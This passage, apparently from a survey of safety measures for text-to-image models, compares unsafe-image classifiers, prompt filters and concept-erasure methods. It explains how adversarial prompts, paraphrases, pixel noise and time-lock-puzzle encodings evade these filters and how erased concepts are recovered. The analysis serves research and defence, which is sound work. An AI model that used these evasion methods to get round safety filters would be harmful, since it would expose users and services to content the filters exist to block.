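Most of these classifiers were trained on photographs and other pictures collected online, but they now have to classify generated images. On UnsafeBench's sexual category, Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 of 0.833 for real pictures and 0.727 for generated ones. F1 also fell for LAION's detector, from 0.783 to 0.678, and for NudeNet, from 0.650 to 0.596. It rose from 0.692 to 0.815 for MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures.

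MultiHeaded's F1 rose on the generated images while other classifiers' fell, which suggests that training data is the main cause of the lower scores. All the classifiers were tested on the same images, so if the cause were that unsafe images were rarer in the generated set, their scores would all have moved in the same direction.

Qu and colleagues found that the generated pictures were noisier and more complex than the real ones, and that CLIP's embeddings of the two kinds formed separate groups. When they clustered the misclassified images, they found that many of the generated ones were in an artistic style and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures.

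To check whether these features caused the errors, the researchers made painted and grid versions of real unsafe pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variants. NudeNet, Q16 and LAION's detector generally made more mistakes as the painted style grew stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the test is stronger evidence of a causal link than the clusters are, because the content stayed the same while the appearance changed.

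The researchers labelled pictures by content regardless of style, so a classifier trained under a policy that exempts art would score lower here. The gap may also differ for today's generators. Stable Diffusion's early output had a recognizable look, and a classifier would have less trouble with generated pictures that closely resemble photographs.

### Small changes to the pixels

A classifier should give the same verdict when a picture changes in ways that a person would hardly notice. Qu and colleagues tested this on samples of 500 pictures that each classifier had judged correctly. All five conventional classifiers kept at least 99.9% of their correct verdicts when random noise was added. The researchers also used three algorithms to calculate noise of the same strength that was meant to mislead the classifier. Under the most effective algorithm, none of the five kept more than 0.3% of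 its correct verdicts.

The two smaller vision-language models were more robust, keeping 47% to 71% of their correct classifications against the same algorithm. Averaged over all four kinds of noise, the conventional classifiers kept 29% to 51% and the vision-language models 56% to 73%. These averages overstate robustness because they include the harmless random noise. Without it, NudeNet's average on real pictures drops from 30% to under 7%.

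NudeNet did worst, perhaps because its training set was relatively small, while the others build on models trained on hundreds of millions of images. Most classifiers were also easier to mislead with AI-generated images, because their initial predictions on those images were less confident and a smaller alteration to the image could change them.

This noise is a limited threat to a hosted image generator, because calculating it requires a copy of the classifier and users never receive the unfiltered picture. It matters more for a social network that checks uploads with a publicly available classifier. Keeping the classifier secret is only a partial defence, since Alecci and colleagues found that simple edits made without knowledge of the classifier changed some unsafe verdicts to safe on three commercial services.

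### Newer classifiers

Developers have tried to fix these weaknesses with broader training data and larger models. Qu and colleagues used 80% of UnsafeBench to train PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that takes a list of forbidden categories along with the picture. They trained it to follow the list by sometimes pairing an unsafe picture with a list that left out the relevant category and labeling the pair "safe". A service that allows gore but forbids hate can therefore use the same classifier as one that forbids both.

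On the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench, PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Simple CLIP probes trained on the same data did slightly better, at 0.859. On five datasets from other sources, PerspectiveVision averaged 0.81, GPT-4V 0.79 and the probes 0.70. The paper gives higher averages for all three, but these do not match its scores for the separate datasets. The probes had apparently learned what was typical of UnsafeBench's images as well as what made them unsafe.

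PerspectiveVision's robustness improved more. Across the four kinds of noise, it kept an average of 95% of its correct classifications on UnsafeBench and 91% on generated images from another dataset.

Xu and colleagues built SafeVision, a classifier based on a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They collected its training pictures from LAION-400M and kept those that four other vision-language models agreed were harmful. Harmful pictures that all four models missed would not have entered the training set, so SafeVision may miss similar ones. SafeVision takes about 0.3 seconds per picture, compared with 5 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a developer can add a category by describing it in words. On the researchers' own two test sets, it was right 92.0% and 91.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o. Its lead was much smaller on UnsafeBench, where it scored 71.4%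 and GPT-4o scored 70.3%.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports an F1 of 88.6% for a Google classifier on UnsafeBench's sexual images, compared with 80.3% for GPT-4o mini. But the classifier's developers first relabelled the test images under Google's own policy, which sharply reduced the number that counted as unsafe, so the score can't be compared with the 2024 results. The policy made a large difference to LlavaGuard, another classifier in the same test, whose F1 rose from 63.0% with its original policy to 80.0% with Google's.

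In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues argue that classifiers built on CLIP fall short partly because their training datasets are small. They had ten annotators label 68,000 real and generated images and used these to train ImageGuard, another classifier based on a vision-language model. They report that ImageGuard detects risks that OpenAI's GPT models miss.

The older classifiers are still used, mostly to evaluate safety methods. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced NudeNet and Q16 with a general vision-language model because their fixed categories could not cover subjects such as propaganda. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still used both to evaluate its safety method. A method that passes such a test may have reduced nudity and obvious gore but left hateful images as common as before.

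Commercial services have gaps in coverage too. According to Alecci and colleagues, as of July 2026 OpenAI's free moderation service for developers checked images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but applied its hate and harassment categories only to text.

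## Adversarial prompts and the filters that read them

Of the two kinds of evasive prompt, the adversarial kind is easier to define precisely. Yang and colleagues, who built an automated attack called SneakyPrompt, define it relative to another prompt that the filter already blocks. Let M(p) be the picture a generator makes from prompt p, and let F(M, p) be 1 if the safety filter blocks the request and 0 if it passes. If the filter blocks the target prompt p_t, then p_a is adversarial relative to p_t when

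$$F(M, p_a) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M(p_a) \approx M(p_t)$$

where ≈ means that the two pictures have a similar meaning.

An attack succeeds only if its prompt passes the filter and produces a forbidden image. If a service forbids pictures of dogs, a request for a teapot passes the filter but is not an attack, because no dog appears. A study that counted only passes would therefore exaggerate the danger. TextBugger, an older method for misleading text classifiers, and SneakyPrompt both got past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter 100% of the time. But TextBugger's pictures were less like the forbidden ones. They scored 166 on FID, a measure of how far apart two sets of images are, compared with 108 for SneakyPrompt's.

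The definition applies however p_a is found, so it also covers a fluent euphemism written by hand. But researchers designed most of the filters below with automatically found strings in mind.

### Where filter and generator disagree

A prompt filter and an image generator are separate programs, usually trained on different text. One filter in the SneakyPrompt tests was trained on Reddit posts, while Stable Diffusion's text encoder was trained on text that accompanied images. The generator uses only the prompt's embedding, and a string that means nothing on Reddit can still have an embedding close to that of a forbidden phrase.

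The prompts that produce one kind of forbidden image occupy a region of the embedding space, and the filter's boundary divides that space into blocked and permitted text. Unless the boundary encloses the whole region, some of these prompts are permitted, and those are the adversarial prompts. Moving the boundary outwards blocks more of them but also causes more false alarms.

Yang and colleagues compared each filter's score with the content of the picture. The Reddit-trained filter, which blocks anything that scores above 0.5, gave the original prompts an average of 0.976 and the adversarial ones 0.482. The CLIP similarity between the picture and the original prompt fell only from 0.298 to 0.267. The comparison is a little circular, because the researchers also used CLIP similarity to choose the adversarial prompts.

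Every filter in this comparison, except a keyword list that gives only 0 or 1, scored the adversarial prompts between 0.41 and 0.48 on average. A slightly lower threshold would have caught many of them, but it probably would not have stopped the attack for long, since the attacker could keep searching for prompts that scored even lower.

### The SneakyPrompt tests

Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who pays for each prompt sent to a hosted model and never sees the embedding, but can run a public text encoder locally. The one-time success rate was the same whether or not this encoder matched the hosted model's, so keeping the encoder secret offers little protection if a similar one is public.

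The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for forbidden pictures, and another 100 about cats and dogs as a harmless stand-in. They tested six filters on Stable Diffusion and the unknown filter that OpenAI ran on DALL-E 2. The last column of the table shows how often prompts that had already worked once worked again.

| Filter | Original prompts blocked | Passed in a one-time attack | Passed on re-use |
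|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 63% | 100% | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 71.52% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 82% | 100% | 69.71% |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 59.25% |
| DALL-E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.15% | 100% |

The attack's average one-time bypass rate against the six Stable Diffusion filters was 96.37%. Its rate against DALL-E 2 was much lower, but none of the six earlier methods in the comparison got past that filter more than 1% of the time. These results are for models from 2022, and researchers have since retested the attack on newer services.

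The built-in filter let through 37% of the original prompts, so many users would not have needed an adversarial prompt. A text filter gives the same prompt the same result until someone updates the filter, so a prompt that gets through once can be shared and reused until then. An image filter checks a new picture each time, so a reused prompt may fail because some of those pictures look more like what the filter was trained to find.

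Yang and colleagues also conclude that larger filters are more robust, because the text classifier, with 67 million parameters, did best of the six. This is weak evidence because the filters also differed in type and training data.

### Flagging improbable text

Many strings found by automatic search look odd, so a filter could check how probable the text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens,

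$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. If every token in a four-token prompt has probability 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one of the four has probability 1/100,000, it rises to 100. In a prompt of twenty tokens, the same odd token would raise the perplexity only to about 16, so a filter should also check the least probable stretch of the text and not just the average.

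A filter that flags improbable text doesn't need a list of forbidden concepts. But it could raise false alarms on the rare names, misspellings, foreign words and strings of style keywords that people also type, and it could miss a fluent euphemism, which may be probable text.

Yang and colleagues tested a crude version that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word. Combined with Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, it cut TextBugger's one-time success rate from 100% to 36.38%, because TextBugger often misspells words. SneakyPrompt's rate stayed at 100% when the researchers restricted it to common English words. Testing the filter only against TextBugger would have made it look far more effective than it was.

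### Classifying the generator's own embedding

A filter that checks the embedding the generator uses instead of the words in the prompt should be harder to evade. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) presents such a filter, built on the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses.

Latent Guard checks the prompt against each concept on a blacklist, such as "murder". Plain cosine similarity does this badly, because the other words in the prompt also affect its embedding. Latent Guard therefore uses cross-attention to give more weight to the tokens related to the concept. In simplified form, for a one-token concept c,

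$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_c\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}_c\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{p,c} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here **q**_c comes from the concept's embedding, **k**_i and **v**_i come from the embedding of the prompt's i-th token, and d is their length. In "a man gets murdered", nearly all the weight should fall on "murdered". The filter blocks the prompt if **h**_{p,c} is close enough to the embedding of any concept c on the list.

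To train these layers, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around harmful concepts and then remove the harm from each prompt, turning "a man gets murdered" into "a man gets kissed". Training moved the harmful prompt's embedding towards the concept and the harmless version's embedding away from it. Without the harmless versions, the filter's AUC on adversarial prompts fell from 0.908 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that the filter gives a random harmful prompt a higher risk score than a random harmless one.

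The table shows accuracy on three test sets, each half harmful and half harmless. The harmful prompts name the concept, use a synonym for it, or replace it with an adversarial string.

| Filter | Named | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 |
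| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 |

The keyword list did little better than guessing once the keyword was gone from the prompt. The language model was more accurate on adversarial strings than on plain requests. Because the harmless prompts were the same in both tests, it must have flagged more of the disguised requests than of the plain ones, probably because the nonsense looked suspicious. That supports flagging odd text, at least while attackers use conspicuous strings.

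Latent Guard did nearly as well on 145 concepts it wasn't trained on, so a developer can extend the blacklist without retraining. It was less accurate on prompts from other sources, scoring 0.794 on those from *Unsafe Diffusion* and 0.701 on a mix of prompts from an older benchmark and harmless captions, even after the researchers tuned the threshold on each set. On the *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts, accuracy dropped to 0.548 when they kept only a tenth of the blacklist. The filter takes about 1 millisecond per prompt, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model.

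Liu and colleagues don't give a separate false-alarm rate, but their figures set a limit on it. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of recall r and the share of harmless prompts that pass, 1 − f. For the prompts that name the concept,

$$\frac{r + (1-f)}{2} = 0.868 \;\Rightarrow\; f = r - 0.736 \leq 0.264$$

The filter wrongly blocked somewhere between 0% and 26% of the harmless prompts. A rate of 26% would be too high for a commercial product, but these prompts were unusually hard to classify because most differed from a harmful one by only a few words.

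The adversarial strings in this test matched the text encoder's embedding of a harmful prompt. The researchers did not design them to evade Latent Guard, so 0.829 is its accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Latent Guard's extra layers also have a decision boundary, and they will classify some forbidden requests as safe.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a smaller part of the embedding. Stable Diffusion's encoder adds an end marker to every prompt, and they found that the marker's embedding summarises the whole text. A three-layer network classifies that embedding as safe or unsafe. When the network classifies a prompt as unsafe, SafeGuider changes some of the prompt's tokens and generates a harmless picture instead of refusing.

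Attack success was at most 1.12% for prompts with injected strings, such as those from Ring-A-Bell, an attack developed to test concept erasure. It ranged from 1.34% to 5.48% for prompts that replaced explicit words with other language, which suggests that strange strings are easier to recognize than natural wording. In the same comparison, commercial moderation services let through between 2.06% and 99.16% of attacks.

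Qi and colleagues also report a generation success rate of 100% for harmless prompts. SafeGuider produces a picture even when it flags the prompt, so this rate does not mean that the filter never flags harmless prompts. A user whose harmless request was misclassified would get an altered picture and might never know why.

### Turning the embedding back into words

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the embedding that would guide the generator, but has a language model turn it into an ordinary sentence with the same meaning. GuardT2I then checks that sentence with a blacklist and a prompt classifier, as described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024).

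On the service that forbids images of dogs, a user might replace "dog" with a nonsense string whose embedding is similar. If the decoder turns the prompt into "a dog asleep on a sofa", even a simple keyword list will catch it. A moderator can also read the sentence and see why the filter blocked the request, which a similarity score alone can't show.

The method depends on the decoder. If the decoder leaves out the dog, the second stage has nothing to find, and if it adds a dog that wasn't there, a harmless request gets blocked. The decoder may also turn one euphemism into another. In 2024, *GuardT2I* reported that the method beat OpenAI's and Microsoft's moderation services by a significant margin across several kinds of attack. OpenAI now checks image requests with a language model.

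### Comparing a prompt with harmful and benign concepts

A filter that compares a prompt with one forbidden concept at a time can flag a harmless prompt because of a chance resemblance. "A chef butchering a pig" may be close to a violent phrase, but it is also close to many phrases about cooking. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with collections of both harmful and benign examples.

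A small network first adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding so that the two kinds separate more clearly. The system then finds the 11 nearest examples in each collection and combines their cosine similarities into two numbers, d_harm and d_benign. A second network q turns these into a safety score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q(d_\text{harm},\, d_\text{benign})}}$$

An attacker would then have to make a prompt resemble harmless text in general, and not merely fall below one threshold.

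When the system flags a prompt, it generates the picture but edits it before showing it to the user. It adds noise to one patch at a time to find the patches that contribute most to the harmful meaning, then blurs them. An attacker therefore gets an edited picture instead of the plain yes or no that SneakyPrompt relied on, though a blurred patch may still show the attacker what the filter found.

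At the default setting, Disciplined Diffusion flagged 94% to 99% of the prompts in four harmful sets, two of them from SneakyPrompt. Stable Diffusion's safety filter still classified 14% to 20% of the resulting pictures as harmful. The number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell by 96.7% to 99.7%. All four sets concern sexual content, so the results don't show how the method would handle hate or violence.

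Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. On the same SneakyPrompt set, the reduction was 99.5% in one test and 92.8% in another. It was only 74.5% when Zhang and colleagues blocked flagged prompts outright, although a filter that flags 99% of the prompts should have prevented nearly all the pictures.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts. Pictures made from 25,000 ordinary captions matched their captions almost as well with the defence as without it (average CLIP scores of 24.45 and 24.56). This suggests that serious damage to harmless pictures was rare, but an average could hide a small share of badly damaged ones. Zhang and colleagues used attack prompts from earlier work and did not test an attacker who knew how Disciplined Diffusion worked.

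### Can a prompt filter be complete?

Each of these filters narrows the gap, and a developer might hope that a better one could close it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can. Their paper is about language models. The argument has four premises:

1. The model will do something harmful if it receives the right prompt.
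2. Innocent users send a great variety of prompts, and the filter must pass nearly all of them.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no full access to its weights. If it were equally powerful, the researchers argue, the developer could use it in place of the model, and would then have to ensure that the filter itself was safe.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing time.

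The standard puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where p and q are secret primes. With r = 2, t = 5 and n = 33, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can therefore shorten the exponent from 32 to 12, its remainder after division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. This gives 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves 4. The saving is trivial here but enormous when t is in the billions. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no one can take the shortcut without knowing the primes.

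Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a request in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model writes text by choosing randomly among possible next words, and a string of random bits can determine those choices. Someone with the same model can work backwards from the text to the bits. The attacker replaces the random bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. These bits look random to anyone without the solution, so the text they produce looks like an innocent prompt.

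The target model has time to recover the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish disguised prompts from innocent ones. If it passes 99% of innocent prompts, it must also pass about 99% of disguised ones.

The proof shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, because it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, but they argue that theoretical weaknesses have often turned into real ones. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that had seemed contrived. They conclude that filtering harmful prompts without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. Applied to every model, this claim goes further than the theorem, which doesn't show that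 any model in use can decode such messages.

The premises fit image generators only loosely. Stable Diffusion's text encoder does a small, fixed amount of computation on each prompt and almost certainly can't solve a long puzzle. A multimodal generator that reasons before it draws fits better, since it might follow a coded instruction that a small filter couldn't decode. But a developer can also use a capable language model as the filter, which weakens the third premise. Latent Guard and GuardT2I also weaken it, because they use an embedding the generator has already computed.

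The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, but it gives little indication of how often a given filter will fail. SneakyPrompt is more relevant to failure rates because it needed no cryptography. A filter that stops 95% of adversarial prompts is still worth having.

The argument still partly applies when the filter rewrites suspicious prompts, as SafeGuider does. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that make only limited edits, provided a hidden signal can survive those edits.

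They also prove that for any model, there is another whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. The proof depends on a definition of harm that is hard to compute. They note that if harm is easy to recognize, an output filter is trivial to build. An openly gory picture is fairly easy to recognize, so the theorem does not rule out a good image classifier for explicit harm. Implied harm is harder to judge, but that is because it depends on context and interpretation, which the proof does not address.

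## Concept erasure and what remains in the model

Concept erasure changes the image generator itself, whereas a prompt filter tries to stop requests for forbidden images from reaching a generator that can still produce them. Erasure succeeds if the model no longer generates the chosen concept and still generates everything else as well as before. The second condition is necessary because a model that produced only grey noise would meet the first.

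Researchers usually test concept erasure by running a classifier on the model's pictures. The classifier should no longer find the erased concept in pictures made from prompts for it, but should still recognize what pictures of other things show. Most published methods do well when the prompt names the concept outright, but the concept often reappears in harder tests.

### Training a model to avoid a concept

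Many erasure methods continue the model's training with a new goal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the general form as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\tilde{c}) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,r) \rVert^2\right]$$

where ε_θ is the edited network's estimate of the noise in the grid z_t at step t, and ε_θ₀ is the original network's. The first term makes the edited model treat the concept c as if the prompt had asked for a replacement c̃, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. The second term keeps its response to an unrelated prompt r unchanged. The developer sets λ to decide how much preservation counts.

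Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, uses only the first term and needs no training pictures, just the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. ESD trains the edited model to go the other way:

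$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t)\right]$$

Suppose each estimate had only two numbers, (2, 1) with no prompt and (3, 4) with the prompt "bicycle". The prompt adds (1, 3). With η = 1, the edited model learns to output (2, 1) − (1, 3) = (1, −2) for the prompt "bicycle".

Gandikota and colleagues derived the formula from the goal of having the edited model give a picture x a probability proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η, where P describes the original model. This makes a picture less likely the more clearly it shows c. By Bayes' rule, log P(c|x) equals log P(x|c) − log P(x) plus a constant, so the logarithm of the edited model's probability is log P(x) − η[log P(x|c) − log P(x)], again up to a constant. The training target has the same form, with noise estimates in place of the gradients of these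 logarithms.

The method has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for art styles. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network and weakens the concept regardless of the prompt, so they used it for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

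On 4,703 test prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts, as detected by NudeNet, from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417 such images, even though its developers had spent 150,000 GPU-hours training it on filtered data.

Raising η erases more of the concept but also does more damage to images of other things. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and lowered the accuracy by 34%. When the researchers erased ten objects, one per model, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasure worked least well on churches, which the classifier still recognized 54.2% of the time because the model had mostly learned to leave off the crosses.

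Unified Concept Editing (UCE) erases concepts without further training. The model's cross-attention layers use matrices to turn the prompt's embedding into signals that shape the picture, and UCE calculates new matrices directly from a formula. With these matrices, the erased concept's embedding produces another concept's signals. For example, a developer could make "weapon" produce the signals that "tool" originally produced. The developer can also list concepts to preserve, and their signals stay nearly the same.

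AdvUnlearn and STEREO add adversarial training. According to Li and colleagues, AdvUnlearn replaces the concept's name in the first term of the general objective with an adversarial prompt that still brings the concept back, so the model also learns to ignore text near the name. STEREO alternates between searching for inputs that recover the concept and erasing it again.

### Steering during generation

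A developer can also leave the weights alone and steer each picture as the model makes it. Diffusion models already have a mechanism for this. At each step, the program exaggerates the effect of the prompt by using

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

with α above 1, where y is the user's prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a push away from unwanted content. ESD in effect trains such a push into the weights.

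Gandikota and colleagues compared Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD-x on art styles. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The average was 3.21 for pictures from the unedited model, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 with ESD-x.

Like a separate safety filter, steering is easy to switch off in an open-weight model. It also slows the generation of every picture. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that three newer steering methods increased generation time by 14.4% to 125.8% on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. At $4 an hour for a graphics processor, that adds about $110 to $960 per million pictures. A company that hosts its own model may find that acceptable, since steering lets it add or drop a forbidden concept without changing the weights.

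### Descriptions that avoid the name

Gandikota and colleagues (2023) wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) tested that kind of claim in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* They assumed the attacker had a text encoder, such as CLIP's, but no access to the model under test. Their adversarial prompts raised the rate of forbidden output by more than 30% for most of the removal methods, which included ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion.

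The result suggests that these methods mostly cut the link between a concept and its obvious words. During training, a model connects a concept with many texts, including some that no person would think of. If the edit covers only the concept's name and closely related words, other texts can still produce the concept. The attacker didn't need the erased model to find these texts because the edit had left their links to the concept much as they were in the original model.

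Ordinary language can also bring back an erased concept. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, from bicycles and celebrities to brand logos and categories of unsafe content. It used ChatGPT to write synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions that never named the concept, and checked with human raters that people understood them. Most methods did noticeably worse on these prompts than on ones that named the concept. For example, a model from which dogs had been erased would still draw one when the prompt described a loyal companion with a wagging tail, which an innocent user might well type.

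Tests of whether erasure preserves other concepts can also miss damage, because researchers often use randomly chosen concepts, which are the least likely to be damaged. Most of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested did more damage to concepts that looked like the erased one. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that the damage spreads to visually similar and related concepts, using tests such as erasing cats and then asking the model for tigers and cheetahs, or erasing goldfish and asking for koi.

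It is sometimes unclear how much concept erasure should remove, such as whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should still be able to paint like Edvard Munch. This is at least as hard to decide for unsafe content, since a model that can no longer draw a wound may also fail to draw a surgeon's hands or a bowl of cherries.

Wei and colleagues also found that the methods increased the models' bias towards drawing men and white people, to varying degrees. Generating a picture took 2 to 8 times as long as with the original model. Changing only the values of a model's weights shouldn't slow it down, so the extra time probably came from added components or slower code.

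### Avoidance and destruction

If an erased model draws a sofa when asked for a dog, it might have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it might still have the ability but avoid using it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first case destruction and the second avoidance. In destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to generate it and produces something nearby instead. Avoidance happens when the edit interferes with that guidance.

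The picture alone can't settle the matter. A diffusion model produces a coherent image even from a meaningless string, so a plausible sofa is compatible with either explanation. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to bring the concept back in several ways:

- **Optimised inputs.** They fitted an embedding to the erased model so that it would generate the concept, or searched for an adversarial prompt that had the same effect.
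- **Visual context.** They gave the erased model a picture of the concept with a part missing, or a picture that the original model had begun and the erased one had to finish.
- **Added noise.** They put extra randomness into each denoising step, which lets the model wander into pictures that it would otherwise steer around.
- **Tracing.** They watched what the model drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger.

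They applied these probes to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing ten objects and three art styles, one at a time. They tested UCE, ESD, STEREO and three other methods. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and edits the model so that they no longer do. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

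The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. For the "Finished picture" column, the original model had completed 10 of the 50 steps. The last column shows how often the classifier recognized unrelated concepts, so a high number is good there.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
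|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

Under ordinary prompts, all seven erasure methods appear to work, and the differences between them are small. The methods that best resist recovery of the erased concept also damage the model most. When prompted with a learned embedding, UCE generates the concept in 71.2% of images and STEREO in 6.3%, but STEREO generates recognizable images of unrelated things only 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

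STEREO is worse than UCE at drawing in general, but this can explain only a small part of the difference in their recovery rates. A rough check is to divide each model's recovery rate by its success rate on unrelated concepts. For UCE this gives 71.2 / 75.0, or 95%, so with the right input it draws the erased concept about as well as anything else. For STEREO it gives 6.3 / 52.8, or 12%.

Some probes give stronger evidence than others that a concept remains in the model. A learned embedding gives the model information about the concept, and a half-finished picture gives it even more, so some of what returns may come from the probe. Gradient ascent's low scores show that the probes can't make every model produce the concept. The test with missing parts is harder to interpret because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the parts that had never been hidden. It recognized the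 concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every method. When Lu and colleagues measured CLIP similarity inside the hidden part alone, the unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7.

Added noise also accounts for only part of the rate at which erased concepts reappear. For UCE, the concept appeared in 21.9% of images with added noise, compared with 18.3% from an ordinary sampler with some randomness. For ESD-u, the added noise made a larger difference, raising the rate from 13.8% to 27.7%.

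The tracing results fitted the two categories fairly well. As gradient ascent and the task-vector method grew stronger, the model kept producing the same substitute. ESD's replacements varied more, much like pictures made without a prompt. STEREO fits neither category neatly. It withstood optimised inputs but drew the concept in 21.2% of the pictures it had to finish after ten steps, up from 3.2% after five. Lu and colleagues tested 13 concepts, all of them things or styles with a definite look. They did not test abstract ideas such as violence, which matter more for safety and are probably harder to remove.

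### Restoring a concept from inside

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct audit in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, changing the signals inside the model during generation while leaving the prompt and weights alone. They chose which signals to change using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features that had responded to the concept in the original model and responded less after the erasure edit, then added the original response back. As a control, they added a signal of the same size spread over random features.

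The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suppressed pictures to test. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of the test images, depending on the method, compared with at most 6% with the random signal. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control's and the difference was statistically significant. The concept recovered in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 5 of the 19 involving art styles and 9 of the 20 involving characters and logos.

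The edited models could still turn a few dozen features into the forbidden content. But this doesn't establish that the content was still stored in them, because the features came from the original model and could produce it even when the prompt described something else. The edit might have blocked a path that the added features bypassed, or the features might have supplied much of what was missing.

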